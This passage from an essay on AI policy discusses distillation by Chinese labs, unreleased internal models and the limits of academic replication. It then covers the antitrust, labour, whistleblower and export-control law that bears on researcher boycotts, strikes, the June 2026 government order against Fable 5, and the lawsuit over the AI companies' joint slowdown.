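The number of exchanges does not show how much a model improved. SCSP itself warns that test results can't show whether Chinese companies progressed by copying or by good engineering. The accusers also have a reason to favor copying as the explanation, since a rival that only copies seems less impressive and easier to restrict.

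Better evidence may come soon. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90–99%. If distillation is as important as the agencies believe, and other American companies adopt similar safeguards, Chinese models that started training after October should fall further behind. If the lag stays the same, the Chinese companies' own work explains more of their success. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably came too early to show the effect.

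Open science is vulnerable if it relies on distillation, because distillation requires access to closed models. An open developer who trains a model on Claude's answers needs Anthropic to keep selling access to Claude. Such a developer can stay close behind a closed company for years and still have no way to catch up if the company stops releasing its best models.

### Models that stay inside the company

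The measured lags compare public models, but a company can use a model before it sells it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 63 days before it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Raschka measures Ergo's lag as 177 days from Fable 5's release. If Mythos Preview would have matched Fable 5's score, Ergo's lag from the announcement would be 240 days. Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it.

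Open developers also have unreleased models, so the true gap between open and closed laboratories could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released models. But a closed company has more reason to delay a release. If AI can speed up AI research, the company's best model may be worth more to its own researchers than to customers, and outsiders cannot measure or distil it while it is unreleased. The lag between released models could then stay at three months while the true lag grew.

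### What researchers could still reproduce

Academics who want to reproduce a frontier language model have none of the main advantages that helped earlier scientists. Replication is expensive, no public funder spends as much as the leading companies, and a company that announces its models in blog posts doesn't need a journal's approval. Universities also lack the companies' users, so they couldn't copy some training methods even if they understood them fully. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could dominate by training models directly on their users' feedback.

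Specialised scientific models are easier to reproduce. If a company keeps a model of proteins, materials or the weather to itself, a few laboratories with public data and an ordinary grant may be able to rebuild it, as they did with AlphaFold 3. Scientists can also reproduce individual methods, particularly in post-training, where a group can test an idea on a small model.

Companies also still want scientific credit for some of their work, so a journal could refuse to publish claims about a model that its reviewers cannot run. Mathematicians can check a proof without seeing the model that found it, but biologists cannot check a model's predictions about a new drug that way. *Nature* made an exception for AlphaFold 3, and scientists recovered some of the lost access only after a public protest. A firm rule would work only when a company valued publication more than secrecy.

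## What law and contracts allow researchers to do

Any researcher may turn down work from an AI company. When many researchers agree to do so together, American law may treat their agreement like one between companies, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to people who sell their services as well as to corporations. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification.

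### Two boycotts before the Supreme Court

In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, earned almost all their income by defending people who could not afford a lawyer. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. Most signed a petition agreeing to take no new cases until the city raised their fees, and that September about 90% stopped taking new cases. Within two weeks the criminal courts were close to collapse, and the city raised the rate to $35.

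The lawyers eventually lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990). The justices were willing to assume that the old fees had been too low and that higher ones had improved the defence of the poor, but they held unanimously that the boycott was illegal because its immediate aim was to raise the price of the lawyers' services. They also ruled, by six votes to three, that the government did not need to prove that the lawyers had power over the market.

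Eight years earlier, in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court had protected a boycott. In 1966 black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants. Their demands included desegregated schools, black police officers and an end to verbal abuse by the police. The merchants sued, and a state court ordered the organisers and many participants to pay $1.25 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that the First Amendment protects a nonviolent political boycott, so the merchants could recover only losses caused by violence or threats.

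In 1990 the justices distinguished the residents of Claiborne County, who were customers seeking equal treatment, from the lawyers, who were competitors seeking more money. The residents had also demanded that shops hire black clerks, so the distinction is not exact. It is also unclear how far the protection extends to other political causes, because the residents were defending constitutional rights and nobody has a constitutional right to see a company's weights. But a political boycott of an AI conference would look similar to a campaign by the National Organization for Women, which urged groups not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. In 1980 a federal appeals court refused to apply the Sherman Act to that campaign.

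### Reviewers, data contractors and strikers

Academics who refuse to referee a company's papers until it releases the code behind them are probably legally safe, because they don't sell refereeing and the code would benefit science in general. Their position would be weaker if the organisers ran start-ups that competed with the company and wanted its code for their own products. If they demanded $500 for each review, they would be withholding work to get more money, as the lawyers did.

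Contractors who sell training data face a much greater risk. Suppose 100 mathematicians earn $80 an hour writing problems for an AI company and agree not to work for less than $120. Their agreement is price-fixing, even if the company is rich and they are underpaid. A conditional pledge would make their position worse because it would be written proof of the agreement, as the lawyers' petition was. Each mathematician may decide independently to refuse the work. They may also lobby together for a legal minimum rate, but under the 1990 ruling they may not stop work together to get one.

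Some contractors have more legal freedom to act together. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that jockeys in Puerto Rico could refuse to race in a dispute over pay, even though they were independent contractors, because they were selling only their labour. Someone paid by the hour to write problems could try the same argument, though it would be harder to make for someone selling a finished dataset. European Commission guidelines adopted in 2022 let many self-employed people who work alone bargain collectively with large customers.

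The 100 paid testers who want a company to publish its safety results fall between the two Supreme Court cases. Like the lawyers, they sell a service and withhold it together, but they aren't asking for more money. A court would probably ask what they stood to gain from publication. They could compare themselves to the residents of Claiborne County if they hoped to learn which models were dangerous, but the comparison would be much weaker if they planned to sell a product based on the results.

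Laws that Congress passed in 1914 and 1932 exempt employees from antitrust law when they combine over pay and conditions, so engineers at OpenAI and Google could strike at the same time. Most contractors lack this exemption. Employees would lose it if they joined with their employers to limit competition. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had worked with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere. Several AI executives say they too want to slow AI development, so staff planning a strike across several companies would be wise not to coordinate it with management.

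### Who can strike without losing their job

An exemption from antitrust law does not stop an employer from dismissing strikers. That protection comes from the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which covers employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In 1962, for example, the Supreme Court protected seven machinists who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop in Baltimore. The Act excludes many of the people who might want to take part in a protest over AI:

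| Person | Federal protection for a joint protest over working conditions |
|---|---|
| Engineer at an AI company | Yes |
| Head of a research team | Usually none, as a supervisor or manager |
| Freelance writer of training data | None, unless the person is really an employee |
| Professor at a private university | Often none |
| Professor at a state university | None; state law decides, and it often bans strikes |

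In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the full-time faculty of Yeshiva, a private university, were managers, because they effectively decided what the university taught, how it graded students and whom it admitted. Managers are excluded from the federal law that protects private-sector employees' right to unionize. Professors at private universities who have less say over how their university is run may still qualify as employees under that law. Britain has no such exclusion, and academics of every rank there have gone on strike together.

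Senior researchers at AI companies have the same difficulty. Those who are hardest to replace often decide which experiments to run or when a model is ready, and a company could argue that this makes them managers. Directing AI agents should not make anyone a supervisor, though, since the Act defines supervisors by their authority over other employees. Many engineers could therefore keep the legal protection of ordinary employees even if automation gives them the work of a team leader.

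A strike over what a company sells is risky even for employees the Act covers. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians at a North Carolina television station who, during a labour dispute, had handed out leaflets that attacked the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. In 1978 the Court took a broader view of what employees may campaign about, but warned that the Act does not protect campaigns too weakly connected to their interests as employees.

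A company could therefore lawfully fire engineers who strike because a new model might help terrorists. The engineers would have a stronger case if they struck because managers had punished colleagues for reporting the danger, or had made the testing team work through the night to meet a release date. British law similarly protects strikes that are mainly about matters such as pay, conditions and dismissals, and only after a union has held a ballot.

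A lawful strike also carries risk. An American employer cannot dismiss people for striking over pay or conditions, but since 1938 the Supreme Court has allowed it to hire permanent replacements. Replaced strikers then have to wait for a vacancy. The law therefore gives little protection to researchers who are easy to replace, even though they need it more than those who are not.

### Confidentiality, shares and visas

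Most company researchers have signed a confidentiality agreement, which can prevent them from publishing a training method or describing an unreleased model, even in support of a protest. A 2016 federal law makes an exception for people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The exception does not cover disclosures to journalists.

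Companies have also used shares to keep people quiet. OpenAI's exit agreements, which came to light in 2024, threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. Unvested shares are a more ordinary constraint. A researcher with $8 million of shares that vest evenly over four years gives up $5 million by resigning after 18 months. Keeping a pledge to resign would be a large sacrifice for such a person, unless a new employer offered to make up the loss.

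California courts will not enforce an agreement not to work for a competitor, which makes it easier for researchers there to leave. British courts will enforce such an agreement if it is reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year, on full pay.

Foreign researchers have more to lose because many hold H-1B visas, which tie them to a particular employer. Someone who resigns or loses the job usually has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Striking does not by itself end the visa, so an H-1B holder may be safer joining a lawful strike than a mass resignation. But if the strike turned out to be unprotected and the company dismissed the strikers, the 60 days would begin.

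Scientists outside the companies also accept a contract when they open an account. An essay from DeepLearning.AI, *open platforms beat power plays*, likens Anthropic's ban on building competing models with Claude to Microsoft barring customers from writing competing software with its tools. A scientist who breaks the terms can lose access mid-project. Lambert suggests in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that Anthropic should give academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguards on AI research. Anthropic could verify their identities, as a bank does with its customers. This would help university groups, though Anthropic would still decide who counted as a researcher.

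### Whistleblower protection

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees of frontier AI developers a right to report danger, and no contract can remove that right. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

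SB 53 is useful to a safety researcher who finds that a company has hidden a dangerous test result, but much less useful for organising a protest. An engineer who trains models may not be covered, although an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not protect posts on social media or sharing information with an outside evaluator. Sharing information with an outside evaluator was reportedly part of the conduct behind OpenAI's dismissals in October.

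If OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, federal law will also protect staff who report suspected fraud against shareholders, which could include lying to investors about a model's safety. The EU's whistleblower rules are broader. Since August 2026, they have covered breaches of the AI Act, and they protect contractors and former staff as well as employees. They also protect people who disclose breaches publicly in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

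### Export controls and published research

American export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague who is not a permanent resident, this counts as an export to the colleague's home country.

Export controls mostly don't affect academics because they exempt published information and "fundamental research", meaning research that scientists intend to publish and have not agreed to restrict for commercial or security reasons. A Stanford group can develop a training method with a Chinese student and put it online without a licence. The group may lose the exemption if a company pays for the work and can veto publication, but not if the company only asks to read the paper first and remove its own secrets. Researchers who value openness therefore have a legal reason, as well as a scientific one, to refuse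 contracts that restrict publication.

The exemption also favours open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not of published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Sanctions are a separate body of law, and a conference cannot provide services to a sanctioned institution just because the research is published openly.

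### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The exemption protects what scientists publish but not their access to tools. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5. Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said the government had given it no specific details of the security concern, according to *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

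Anthropic took both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). It presumably had no quick way to check each customer's nationality, so American scientists lost access too. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and Anthropic restored the models the next day.

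A scientist who started using Fable 5 in the week of its release would have faced both the dispute over Anthropic's hidden limits and the government's order within four days of the release. Neither Anthropic nor the government had consulted scientists like her. A better contract with Anthropic could not have prevented the second interruption, because a contract cannot override a government order. She could have kept working if she had been using an open-weight model on her university's machines. Eighteen days is a short delay for most research, but she could not have known on 12 June how long it would last.

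The order also made independent advice look riskier. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that worries about Chinese access and a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alarmed the administration. To help assess Amazon's concerns, Anthropic brought in a leading security researcher who had helped the Defense Department set up its programme of rewards for finding software flaws. The administration then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat". Other experts may hesitate to do such work if it can make them targets in a political dispute.

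### The companies' own antitrust problem

The Sherman Act also limits what the companies can do together for safety. On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of all such subscribers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the suit mainly concerns the events of 12 September, when Amodei called for a joint slowdown and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed. The subscribers argue that this was an illegal deal that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

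The subscribers have to show an agreement, and four executives praising the same idea in public may not amount to one. Altman's reply welcomed federal safety requirements but did not promise to delay a model. But the companies' own statements could help the subscribers. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had said that it would not pause alone because less cautious developers might catch up, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. A court may find it easier to infer a deal if a company says it would slow down only if its rivals did, and then all of them slow down. The subscribers would also have to prove a loss, which would be difficult if the companies kept releasing better models on schedule.

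The subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even for an exemption. This fits the 1990 ruling, in which the justices repeated that competitors may lobby together for almost any law, including one that hurts their rivals. But competitors may not restrict their own output in the meantime to pressure the government.

Safety is a weak antitrust defence for an agreement to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on members competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the Court replied that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition improves safety as well as price, and that judges may not decide otherwise for a particular industry. Many AI researchers think this assumption is false for frontier AI, because racing makes each company cut back on testing. They may be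 right, but under this ruling they would have to persuade Congress rather than a judge.

Joint testing and shared safety methods are much easier to defend. But the companies have had less official advice since 2024, when the US competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked for guidance on safety cooperation that year. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves the companies more room than one would think from the argument over a waiver.

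Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November survey opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would currently challenge a proposed plan. One respondent preferred guidance because an agency can change it more easily than Congress can amend a law, which matters when the technology moves quickly. The best argument for an exemption is that a business review letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so the companies could follow the department's advice and still be sued by their subscribers.

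Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. The administration called the companies' own request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a "ruse".

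To avoid unduly favoring the companies, Congress could limit any antitrust exemption to agreements about dangerous capabilities, require the companies to publish those agreements, and let independent scientists attend the meetings. It could exclude any deal on prices, hiring or access for outside researchers. It could also extend the exemption to contractors who jointly refuse work on safety grounds. Otherwise the companies could lawfully agree to delay a model, while the contractors they pay to test it might break the law by agreeing to stop testing.
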